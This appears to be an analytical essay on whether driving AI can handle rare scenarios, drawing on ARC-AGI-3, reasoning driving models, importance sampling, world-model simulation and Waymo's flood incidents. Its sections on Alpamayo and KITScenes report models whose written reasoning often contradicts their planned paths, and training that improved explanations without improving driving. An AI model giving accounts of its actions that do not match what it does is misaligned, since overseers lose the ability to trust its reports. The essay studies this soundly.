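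New drivers still do well for how little they have practiced. A hundred hours of lessons at 30 miles an hour would cover 3,000 miles. Liu and Feng used a figure of about 100 million miles per fatal crash for a car as safe as a person. If that figure holds for human drivers as a whole, new drivers with three times the fatal crash rate would have one fatal crash in about 33 million miles, some 11,000 times the distance covered in lessons.

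Prior knowledge can also make people perform worse. In one version of their game, Dubey and colleagues drew the dangers as coins and ice cream, the ladders as fire, and the key and door as spikes and enemies. Players took 6.1 minutes to finish, compared with 4.3 minutes when plain blocks hid what each object was. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess and the rewards were hidden in the empty space around them. The 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

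Experts make this kind of mistake in emergencies too. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft would have kept flying normally if the crew had held its attitude and engine power steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and he kept pulling back for most of the descent while a warning sounded. All 228 people on board died. One accident is not enough to estimate how often trained people fail in unfamiliar emergencies, but it shows that they can fail despite years of relevant experience.

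People have an advantage on the road that they lacked in that cockpit, because other people arrange many rare situations so that drivers can understand them. A traffic break only works if drivers who have never seen one can guess what it means, so the police use flashing lights and an unmistakable zigzag. Hogan guessed correctly from a signal designed for human drivers. Nobody designs an icy bend or a fallen power line to be understood, so a new driver's general knowledge may be a much poorer guide there.

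## Whether current models can reason about a new situation

Premise 4 of the argument against relying on data is that current systems do not reason from general knowledge the way people do. Marcus last defended it in 2023. Since then, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and researchers have tested these models on unfamiliar games and rare driving scenes. The best models now play the games as efficiently as people do, but the results from driving are much weaker.

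### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that a high score at a task proves little by itself, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task, his formula gives credit of roughly

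$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is the practice it had, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from that practice. The full formula averages this credit over a range of tasks. By this standard, a chess program that needed millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who learns a card game in ten minutes.

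Chollet's original test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, describes the aim as a formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

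The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gets no instructions. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays these games, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting, and later levels recombine the rules into harder puzzles. In a game called ls20, for example, the player moves a block with a pattern on it through a maze, and the level ends when the block reaches a door with the same pattern. Certain squares change the block's pattern when it touches them, and a supply of energy shrinks with every step.

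*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, divides play into exploration, which means finding out how the game works, and execution, which means carrying out a plan. The score counts the actions spent on both. If people needed $h$ actions to finish a level on their first attempt and the model needed $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model failed most levels or that it solved them clumsily.

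People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another in September. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

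The two September scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has a standard harness that gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's input.

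Memory makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described this effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

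The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. But the higher score is more relevant to premise 4, which is about whether any current system can work out an unfamiliar environment, and a developer using Astra would leave its memory on. A person whose only memory between moves was a page of notes would also play worse.

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and kept track of them in its own shorthand. This is close to the ability that Marcus found missing, so premise 4 is not true of all current systems.

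A score of 99.9% on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for its own evaluations is strong evidence that Astra learns new games of this type quickly, but it does not measure how much practice Astra needed to become so quick. The score counts the actions a model takes inside a game and leaves out what the model learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula puts in the denominator. Developers can train on the 25 public games and on imitations of them.

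### Why a game is easier than a freeway

A mistake in these games has little consequence. In an early preview that used three games for the final ranking, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), and the number of steps only broke ties. The current scoring penalises wasted actions more heavily, but a player who loses a level can still try it again. The game also stays paused until the model chooses its next action. Astra's better run cost about $19,000, or $340 per game.

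A driver who meets a traffic break cannot explore this way. Trying to pass the patrol car would show whether passing is allowed, but by then the driver might have reached the workers on the road ahead. The driver can explore only in ways that are safe whatever the rule is, such as slowing down and watching, and has to work out the rest from general knowledge. The games require little general knowledge, because their designers wanted to test how players learn rules they could not already know. Success in the games is therefore good evidence that a model can learn by trial and error, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a new situation correctly the first time.

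### How a reasoning driving model works

An end-to-end driving model goes straight from camera images to a path. A reasoning driving model writes a short explanation in between. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind from Nvidia, which works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns two seconds of images from two front cameras into tokens.
2. A vision-language model takes in these tokens, along with the car's recent movements, and writes a reasoning trace of about 40 tokens. It might write that the car is moving to the right of its lane to avoid construction barriers.
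3. A smaller network, the trajectory decoder, chooses how sharply the car should accelerate and turn at each of 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart.
4. A formula for the motion of a vehicle turns these choices into a path.

The trajectory decoder starts with random numbers and improves them in a few small steps. If $a_t$ is the current version of the plan, $o$ is what the car has observed and $r$ is the reasoning trace, each step is

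$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,v(a_t, o, r),$$

where $v$ is a direction of change that the network has learned and $\delta$ is the size of the step. With $\delta = 0.2$, the decoder needs five steps. The trace $r$ is one of its inputs, so the decoder can use the explanation. But it also has the observations $o$, and nothing in the formula prevents it from ignoring $r$.

Nvidia started with 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. It then trained the model on 700,000 video segments, each with an explanation of the driver's decision. People wrote or checked about a tenth of the explanations, and other AI models wrote the rest. To avoid hindsight, the people who wrote explanations could only cite causes from the two seconds before the decision.

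The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers to the same scene, and training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the group's average. Nvidia tried different combinations of three rewards. For the first, another AI model graded the explanation from 0 to 5. For the second, a program checked whether the explanation matched the path. The third was a measure of safety.

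| Rewards | Grade for reasoning | Agreement between reasoning and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded a driving model only for good explanations, its explanations improved but matched its driving less often. So a model can get better at explaining what a car should do without driving better.

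To test whether reasoning improved the driving, Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same recordings to output only a path. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted paths was off by an average of 0.87 metres with reasoning and 0.99 metres without. A third version wrote brief labels for its intended actions, such as "gentle decelerate", without giving reasons. Its error was 0.93 metres, so about half of the improvement came without any explanation of causes.

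Nvidia also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% of them instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points, so the drop may be due to chance. The distance driven between events that were the car's fault hardly changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres.

### Rare scenarios in a simulator

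*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for reasoning and driving. The high-level model describes the scene and writes an instruction, for example to speed up and make a wide left turn while watching the junction. The low-level model receives the camera image and the instruction, but not the reasoning behind the instruction, and outputs a path. Both began as the same small vision-language model, with about a billion parameters.

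Gao and colleagues tested SteerVLA in CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research. They selected 80 routes covering 11 kinds of long-tail scenario and scored each route out of 100 for progress and safety. SteerVLA averaged 91.91, 8.04 points more than SimLingo, the strongest earlier model.

Nearly all of this gain came from three kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|
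| Construction zone | 62.66 | 96.50 |
| Blocked intersection | 76.86 | 100.00 |
| Traffic accident | 68.91 | 86.33 |
| Emergency vehicle approaching | 70.00 | 76.00 |
| Illegally parked vehicle | 96.00 | 100.00 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 100.00 | 95.00 |
| Average of all 11 kinds | 83.87 | 91.91 |

Reasoning plausibly helps in construction zones and at accidents, where a driver has to work out how other vehicles will share the remaining space. It would help less when a pedestrian steps out and the car just has to brake. But the two-model design may account for much of the gain. SteerVLA beat SimLingo by 4.77 points on the full benchmark of 220 routes, and it was still ahead by 2.87 when Gao and colleagues trained it with SimLingo's original labels, without the reasoning traces or the more detailed instructions.

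These scenarios are also less novel than the term "long-tail" suggests. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) points out that CARLA benchmarks typically test models on the kinds of scenario they trained on. It introduces 17 new kinds and pairs each new route with a familiar one in the same place and traffic. For example, it might pair a route where a pedestrian crosses the road with one where an animal crosses.

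Across seven models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the new routes than on the familiar ones. SimLingo's fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. SteerVLA was not among the seven, so it is unknown whether its reasoning would have helped. The success rate of a program with hand-written rules and perfect information about its surroundings fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the new routes were possible to drive. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program's rules to cover the new scenarios.

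Performance dropped most on routes that required behaviour the models had rarely seen, such as waiting behind a complete blockage. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, but it still did badly when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed. Both models had the information about the scene, but they had learned to follow the lane and go around obstacles, and they kept doing so when they should have stopped.

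### When the reasoning and the driving disagree

Real recordings give a more direct test. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, introduced KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios from south-west Germany. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Many of these are uncommon in research datasets but not on the road, so the dataset tests how models handle unusual driving more than how they handle unprecedented events.

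Each model receives camera images, the car's path so far and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", then plans the next five seconds. Wagner and colleagues compare the plan with several reference paths, because a scene may allow more than one sensible manoeuvre. A plan can score up to 10 if it resembles what the expert driver did, 7 if it is the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, and 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. Jerky or winding paths lose points, and a plan that matches none of the references gets 3.5 at most.

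Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 did best on the 400 test scenarios, with an average score of 5.06. Two end-to-end models without written reasoning, UniAD and DMAD, scored 3.29 and 3.52. But Alpamayo 2's median score was only 3.5, so in a typical scenario its plan did not closely match any of the references.

Wagner and colleagues then checked whether the paths planned by ten reasoning models matched what the models had written. Each model stated how it would steer and change speed over the next three seconds and over the two seconds after that. A small language model sorted these four statements into standard categories, and a program sorted the planned path into the same categories. The share of scenarios in which all four matched ranged from 3% to 50%.

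Wagner and colleagues also turned the written actions into a separate path, using a simple model of a car with fixed settings for commands such as "decelerate" and "steer left". They scored this path in the same way.

| Model | Score for its own path | All four actions match | Written actions better when the two differ | Score for the written actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% | 3.90 |
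| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 76% | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 68% | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 80% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 61% | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 68% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 85% | 3.89 |

Full agreement is a strict standard, since one mismatch out of four fails it. When the written actions were counted individually, between 50% and 77% matched the path. Still, a model that contradicts its own stated actions that often is not reliably following a plan.

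For eight of the ten models, the written actions were usually better than the model's own path. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as good planners behind bad decoders. This is probably mostly right, but the comparison somewhat favours the written actions because they tuned the simple car model on 500 scenarios from the same dataset, whereas the ten models had no such tuning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the tuning rather than from better decisions. The gains were largest for the models whose own paths were worst, which fits either explanation.

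The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. They produced the best paths, which were better than their written reasoning, so making them follow that reasoning would have made them drive worse.

### Does the reasoning cause the better driving?

The scores alone do not establish Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes than other models. AutoVLA writes out its reasoning but scored 3.13, below both UniAD and DMAD. The models also differ in much more than reasoning. UniAD learned to drive from a public dataset of a thousand 20-second scenes, or less than six hours. Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the same family as Alpamayo 2, on 80,000 hours and gave it a far larger network. A model with those advantages might well do better even without reasoning.

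Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They removed the reasoning from four models, either by hiding it from the trajectory decoder or by stopping the model from producing it. Alpamayo 2's score rose from 5.06 to 5.10, Alpamayo 1.5's from 4.69 to 4.81 and AutoVLA's from 3.13 to 3.30, while OneVL's fell from 3.91 to 3.85. Wagner and colleagues also made the two Alpamayo models' reasoning increasingly random until it was nonsense, and the driving got only moderately worse. Alpamayo 2's lead over UniAD therefore can't depend much on the text it writes while driving.

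This result and Nvidia's finding that reasoning improved Alpamayo-R1 could both be correct, because Nvidia tested the effect of training with explanations, while Wagner and colleagues tested the effect of a model reading its own explanations. Learning to explain decisions may make a model better at picking out what matters in a scene, even if it later ignores its explanations. Similarly, a driving student who has to talk through every manoeuvre may learn to check the mirrors, and keep checking them after the talking stops. Nobody has yet tested this possibility directly. Wagner and colleagues also caution that a model can reason internally without writing anything down, and their experiments removed only the written reasoning.

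The better evidence that general knowledge helps comes from models not built for driving. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash received a single front-camera image, the car's past path and the instruction, and had to write the future path as text. They scored 4.05 and 4.18, ahead of both end-to-end driving models. Neither was its developer's strongest model by the autumn of 2026. Their training may have included some driving material, but their general knowledge evidently carried over to a task they had no special training for.

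All these scores come from plans for recorded scenes, where other road users can't react to what the model does. When Wagner and colleagues compared their scoring method with a simulator in which traffic does react, the correlation was 0.59, so a model's ranking on this test is a fair but imperfect guide to how well it would drive.

### Rare diseases

Medicine has many rare cases too, but a diagnosis can usually wait a few minutes, and a doctor can check it before anyone acts on it. DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues presented in a 2025 preprint, takes advantage of both. A central language model receives a description of the patient's symptoms, with genetic data if the clinic has any. It uses other programs to search medical literature, disease databases and records of similar patients. It then proposes diagnoses, looks for evidence for and against each, and searches again if the evidence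 supports none of them. The doctor gets a ranked list of diagnoses with references.

When the symptoms were entered as standard medical terms, DeepRare's top suggestion was right in 57.2% of cases on average across several datasets, compared with 33.4% for the next-best method, a language model that reasoned without these tools. In 109 cases that also had genetic data, DeepRare was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 53.2% for Exomiser, an established program for finding disease-causing genes. Clinical experts agreed with 95.4% of the reasoning they checked.

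DeepRare does not need data from many patients with a disease because it can look up a description, much as a driver can read about traffic breaks in the DMV's handbook. Its first suggestion is wrong in over 40% of cases. That error rate would make a car useless if it applied to the car's first action, but DeepRare can still help a doctor, who will order tests before starting treatment.

### From the right answer to the right action

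Premise 4 no longer holds where it says that machines cannot work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Astra infers the rules of new games with fewer actions than most people, and general-purpose language models can often name a sensible manoeuvre in an unusual street scene. The premise still holds for action, because driving models do not reliably carry out the manoeuvre they have described, and the ones that drive best seem to make little use of their descriptions. In a traffic break, such a model could write that the patrol car is holding traffic back and that the model should stay behind it, but then plan a path through the gap ahead.

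Training can tie a model's stated reasoning more closely to its planned path, as Nvidia showed by rewarding agreement between the two, but this helps only if the reasoning is better than the path it replaces, and for Alpamayo 2 the reasoning was worse. A developer would need to know in which situations to trust the reasoning, and those may be the situations with little data to check it against.

Reasoning also takes time. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to write 40 tokens of reasoning. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about three metres in those 99 milliseconds. SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds, in which the car would travel 73 metres. Gao and colleagues did not try to make SteerVLA faster because they tested it only in simulation, and they expect standard techniques to help. But longer reasoning will still take more time on the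 same hardware. Astra had no time limit on each move of a game, while a driving model has to keep its reasoning to a sentence or two, or slow the car down to gain time for more.

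## Supplying the missing examples by reweighting, search and simulation

Premise 2 of the argument against relying on data is that rare dangerous situations supply few or no examples. Engineers can try to make up for this by giving more weight to the rare examples they have, searching recorded driving for more, or simulating new ones. Only simulation can supply a kind of event that no car has recorded, but a simulated example has to be accurate in the respects that matter, and somebody has to know how the car should respond.

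### Giving rare examples more weight

Training normally adds up a model's errors on all the examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. With reweighting, engineers multiply each error $\ell_i$ by a weight $w_i$ first, so training reduces

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i.$$

Oversampling, which means repeating a rare example many times in the training data, has much the same effect.

Suppose a company has ten million clips of driving, and ten of them show a traffic break. If each of the ten gets a weight of one million, together they count for as much as all the other clips. But this makes the training signal much noisier. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted examples a weighted dataset is worth is

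$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the weights add up to about $2\times10^7$ and their squares to about $10^{13}$, so the ten million clips are equivalent to about 40 equally weighted ones. If 10,000 of the clips showed traffic breaks, each would need a weight of only 1,000, and the dataset would be equivalent to about 40,000 equally weighted clips.

In both cases, the dataset's effective size is about four times the number of traffic breaks in it. Liu and Feng give a limit of about a thousand to one for such techniques, which may therefore matter mainly because datasets with higher ratios tend to have too few rare examples. Even at a million to one, a company with ten billion clips would have 10,000 traffic breaks and might be able to reweight them successfully.

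Large weights also cause false alarms, because the model learns as if traffic breaks made up half of all driving. Suppose some pattern of flashing lights is 10,000 times as likely in a traffic break as in ordinary driving. If one clip in a million shows a traffic break, a clip with that pattern has about a 1% chance of showing one, but the reweighted model would estimate 99.99%. A false alarm may be acceptable if the car only slows down a little, but braking hard on a freeway for no reason could cause a crash.

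Byrd and Lipton found another limit in 2019: the effect of the weights fades as a deep network trains. A simple calculation suggests why. Let $z$ be the lead of the right answer's score over the wrong one's. For common measures of error, once the network gets an example right, the error shrinks roughly as $e^{-z}$. A weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)},$$

so a weight of one million has the same effect as taking 13.8 off the lead. That is a big handicap early in training, when leads are small. But a large network can eventually get every training example right, and as the leads keep growing, a fixed handicap matters less. Weights matter more if training stops early or the network is too small to fit everything.

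### Searching recorded driving

A fleet may have recorded more rare events than its engineers know about. Motional built the search tool described earlier to find them. Tesla proposed shadow mode, which compares what a human driver does with what the driving software would have done and treats disagreements as possible rare events. Liu and Feng found no details of shadow mode in the literature.

An automatic filter can greatly reduce the number of clips that people must watch to find a rare event. Suppose a fleet records a billion clips, of which 1,000 show the event that engineers want. The filter catches 900 of these, but it also picks out 0.1% of the other clips, or about a million. Reviewers then have to watch about 1,100 clips for each real event, compared with a million without the filter. A second filter could reduce the number further.

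However, no filter can find an event the fleet never recorded. Shadow mode also misses cases where the person and the software make the same mistake, and it doesn't work in a robotaxi, which has no one at the wheel. Engineers can search robotaxi recordings for other signs of trouble, such as hard braking or a call to a remote operator, but a car that drives smoothly past a police officer may show neither.

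### Importance sampling

A simulator can produce a rare event as often as engineers like. This distorts the frequencies, which is a problem if they want to know how often a car would crash on real roads. Importance sampling corrects the distortion. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. Each simulated crash counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash, so after $n$ trials the estimated crash probability is

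$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i),$$

where $c(x_i)$ is 1 if the car crashed in trial $i$ and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million. With ordinary trials, estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or about $10^8$ trials. If the simulator produces crashes in 1% of trials, and each crash has the same weight of $10^{-6}/10^{-2} = 10^{-4}$, 100 crashes take only about $10^4$ trials. *Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Deep-Learning-Based Heterogeneous Driver Models* cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which importance sampling needed fewer scenarios than ordinary sampling to give the same test results.

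The method can badly underestimate the crash risk if the simulator leaves out a kind of crash. Suppose half of the car's crashes happen when another driver cuts in and half when the car enters deep water, so each kind has a probability of $5\times10^{-7}$. If the simulator produces cut-in crashes in 1% of trials but never produces deep water, the estimate will be half the true value, even after a million trials have reduced its apparent error to 1%.

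Simulating water crashes too rarely causes a different problem. If they occur in one simulated trial in a million, each has a weight of 0.5. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 trials will include none, and the estimate will again be half the true value. If one does occur, the estimate jumps to about 50 times the true value. The method is right on average, but a single test of this size would be almost useless.

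Engineers also need to know $p(x)$. If they think cut-ins are ten times rarer than they are, their estimate of the rate of cut-in crashes will be ten times too low.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Long scenarios make the weights more uneven. A minute of traffic contains many small decisions by other drivers, and a scenario's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. Suppose the weight for one decision averages 1 and its square averages 1.1. After 100 independent decisions, the square of the overall weight averages $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, so a few scenarios dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng report that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios for this kind of reason. If the simulator changed only three decisions and left the rest as in ordinary traffic, the figure would be about 1.3, but it is difficult to know which decisions to change.

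Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained simulated traffic to concentrate on the decisions that matter. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Simulate ordinary traffic around the car under test.
2. Discard the moments when nothing dangerous could happen, and join up the ones that remain.
3. Train the other vehicles on those moments, so that they learn when a dangerous manoeuvre is most informative.
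4. Use importance sampling to work out how often the resulting crashes would happen in ordinary traffic.

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping. Step 2 applies the idea behind the curse-of-rarity theorem, which is that ordinary examples mostly add noise.

Feng and colleagues tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. Their method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so a test that took 300 million miles in ordinary traffic would take 3,000 to 300,000 miles.

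This is a large gain for testing, but the method trains only the traffic around the car, so developers still have to use the crashes it finds to improve the car's own driving. It also finds only dangers that the simulated traffic can create, such as a vehicle cutting in or braking suddenly, and would miss a flooded street.

Later work has extended this approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) first trains a model of how people drive, which keeps the dangerous manoeuvres realistic, and reports a 44% gain in efficiency over its baseline.

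Other researchers train the driving model itself. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), an adversary disturbs what the model observes, but only at critical moments. Those moments are few, so the adversary produces little training data, and the method needs a separate component to compensate. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a measure of risk to guide training, so the model gets frequent feedback instead of having to learn from occasional crashes.

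### The Waymo World Model

Dense reinforcement learning rearranges traffic that engineers already know how to simulate. A world model, which generates how a scene will look and develop, can also add things that nobody has programmed into a simulator. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments.

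Waymo says most simulation models in the industry learn only from driving data that the developer collected. Genie 3 learned from an extremely large and varied set of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

Waymo's cars rely on lidar as well as cameras, but ordinary video contains no lidar data. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data for its own sensors along with the camera images. The announcement does not explain this step in detail, but Waymo's cars record both kinds of data, which would give the model matching pairs to learn from. Few if any of those pairs would include elephants, so the model would have to infer an elephant's lidar data from what it had learned about other objects.

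Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can change what the car does and see how the scene develops, for instance to find out whether the car could safely have kept going instead of yielding. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene tend to break down visually when the car leaves the recorded route, because they lack images from the new position.
- **Scene layout.** They can alter the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
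- **Language.** They can change the weather or time of day with a written prompt, or ask for an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. A more efficient version simulates longer scenes, such as passing a stopped vehicle on a freeway.

Waymo's impressive demonstrations include a simulated pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car, but the driving system's usual response may already be right for both. Waymo says the model behind these simulations helps prepare the system for rare situations, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

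### Flooded streets

Another simulated scene showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Waymo's cars soon encountered real floods. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) had already listed rain among the conditions its system handled, but driving in rain does not require a car to judge whether it can cross a flooded road.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, says the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

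Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. As an interim remedy, it changed its maps and restricted where and when the cars could operate when flooding was more likely on faster roads. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing it, in a letter dated May 11 (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

On May 20, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. The street had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert, The Next Web reports, and Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on those alerts. A passenger in a different Waymo said the car got past one pool of water, then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected, according to The Washington Times (2026).

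Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston; service in San Antonio was already paused, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. CBS News later wrote that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. But Waymo attributed the Texas pause to forecasts of severe weather, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

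In November, the cars seem to have made the opposite mistake. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes Waymos that stopped at flooded streets on November 18 and blocked traffic. One stood in the lane with the least water, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026), and the mayor counted at least five stuck in the city. Some may have stopped because they broke down in the water. Waymo suspended service that day, and again on November 23 because of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

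Waymo's engineers had thought of floods and could simulate one by February, but the company's cars still mishandled them in April and May. Being able to simulate a rare event is therefore not enough to make a car safe in it. These events do not prove that training on simulated floods fails, because Waymo has not disclosed whether its driving system trained on such scenes, how many it used, or whether they came before the software that failed in April. Simulated floods may also have prevented other failures.

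According to the recall report, the car detected the water, so the error was in how it responded. The Next Web reported that the system had no condition that would make it stop for water, but the recall report leaves the cause blank. Whatever the cause, more images of water would have helped little unless the car also learned when to stop.

The simulated cul-de-sac is also an unusually clear case, since no sensible driver would enter a street with furniture floating in it. Shallow and deep water can look the same from above, but a car should often drive through shallow water and must stop for deep water. Simulated floods would have to cover the range between them, with the correct depth and action for each. Waymo's interim remedy tried to keep the cars away from floods, which works only when somebody can predict where the flood will be.

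### Objections to simulated examples

Someone still has to think of a rare case before a simulator can reproduce it. Automation helps, because a program can combine 50 kinds of weather, 200 objects and 100 behaviours into a million scenes without anyone imagining each one. Dense reinforcement learning can also find dangerous manoeuvres that no engineer listed. These methods work well for new combinations of familiar parts, but not for wholly new kinds of thing, such as the first rental electric scooters.

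A world model also learns from examples, so it may be less accurate on things that were rare in its training data, as CLIP was. Some things that are rare on the road, such as elephants, can be common in video, but traffic breaks may be rare in both. In a simulated traffic break, the patrol car might weave too fast or leave a gap that a real officer would close, and engineers would struggle to notice such errors without real recordings to compare. Converting a dashcam video into a simulation reduces this risk, if somebody has filmed the event.

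Simulated physics may be wrong even when a scene looks right. A model trained on video could generate convincing water that has no consistent depth. Still water also tends to reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, so a simulator that treats it like dry road could teach a car to rely on false lidar signals. However, a simulator only has to be accurate about what determines the right action. If a car should stop before it reaches the water, the simulator doesn't need to model how the car would float. Engineers can compare simulations with recorded events, or put a real car among simulated vehicles, as Feng and colleagues did.

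Even a perfect simulator only predicts the results of an action, and somebody has to decide which results are acceptable. In a simulated traffic break, a car that passed the patrol car might hit nothing and arrive sooner. If training rewarded only progress and the absence of collisions, more simulated traffic breaks would make the car more likely to pass. Engineers could penalise passing the officer, or train the model on how people drive the simulated car, but either way somebody has to know that drivers should stay behind. Simulation can then supply the variety that a single recording lacks, such as traffic breaks at night, in rain, with two patrol cars, and on freeways other than Interstate 280.

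## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and stopping safely

A self-driving car may not need to have learned the right action for a rare situation if it can detect that the situation is unfamiliar, and then slow down, stop or request help from a person. Engineers call this a fallback. A fallback needs no recordings of the rare situation, as long as the car can detect when to use it and using it does no harm.

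### When to decline

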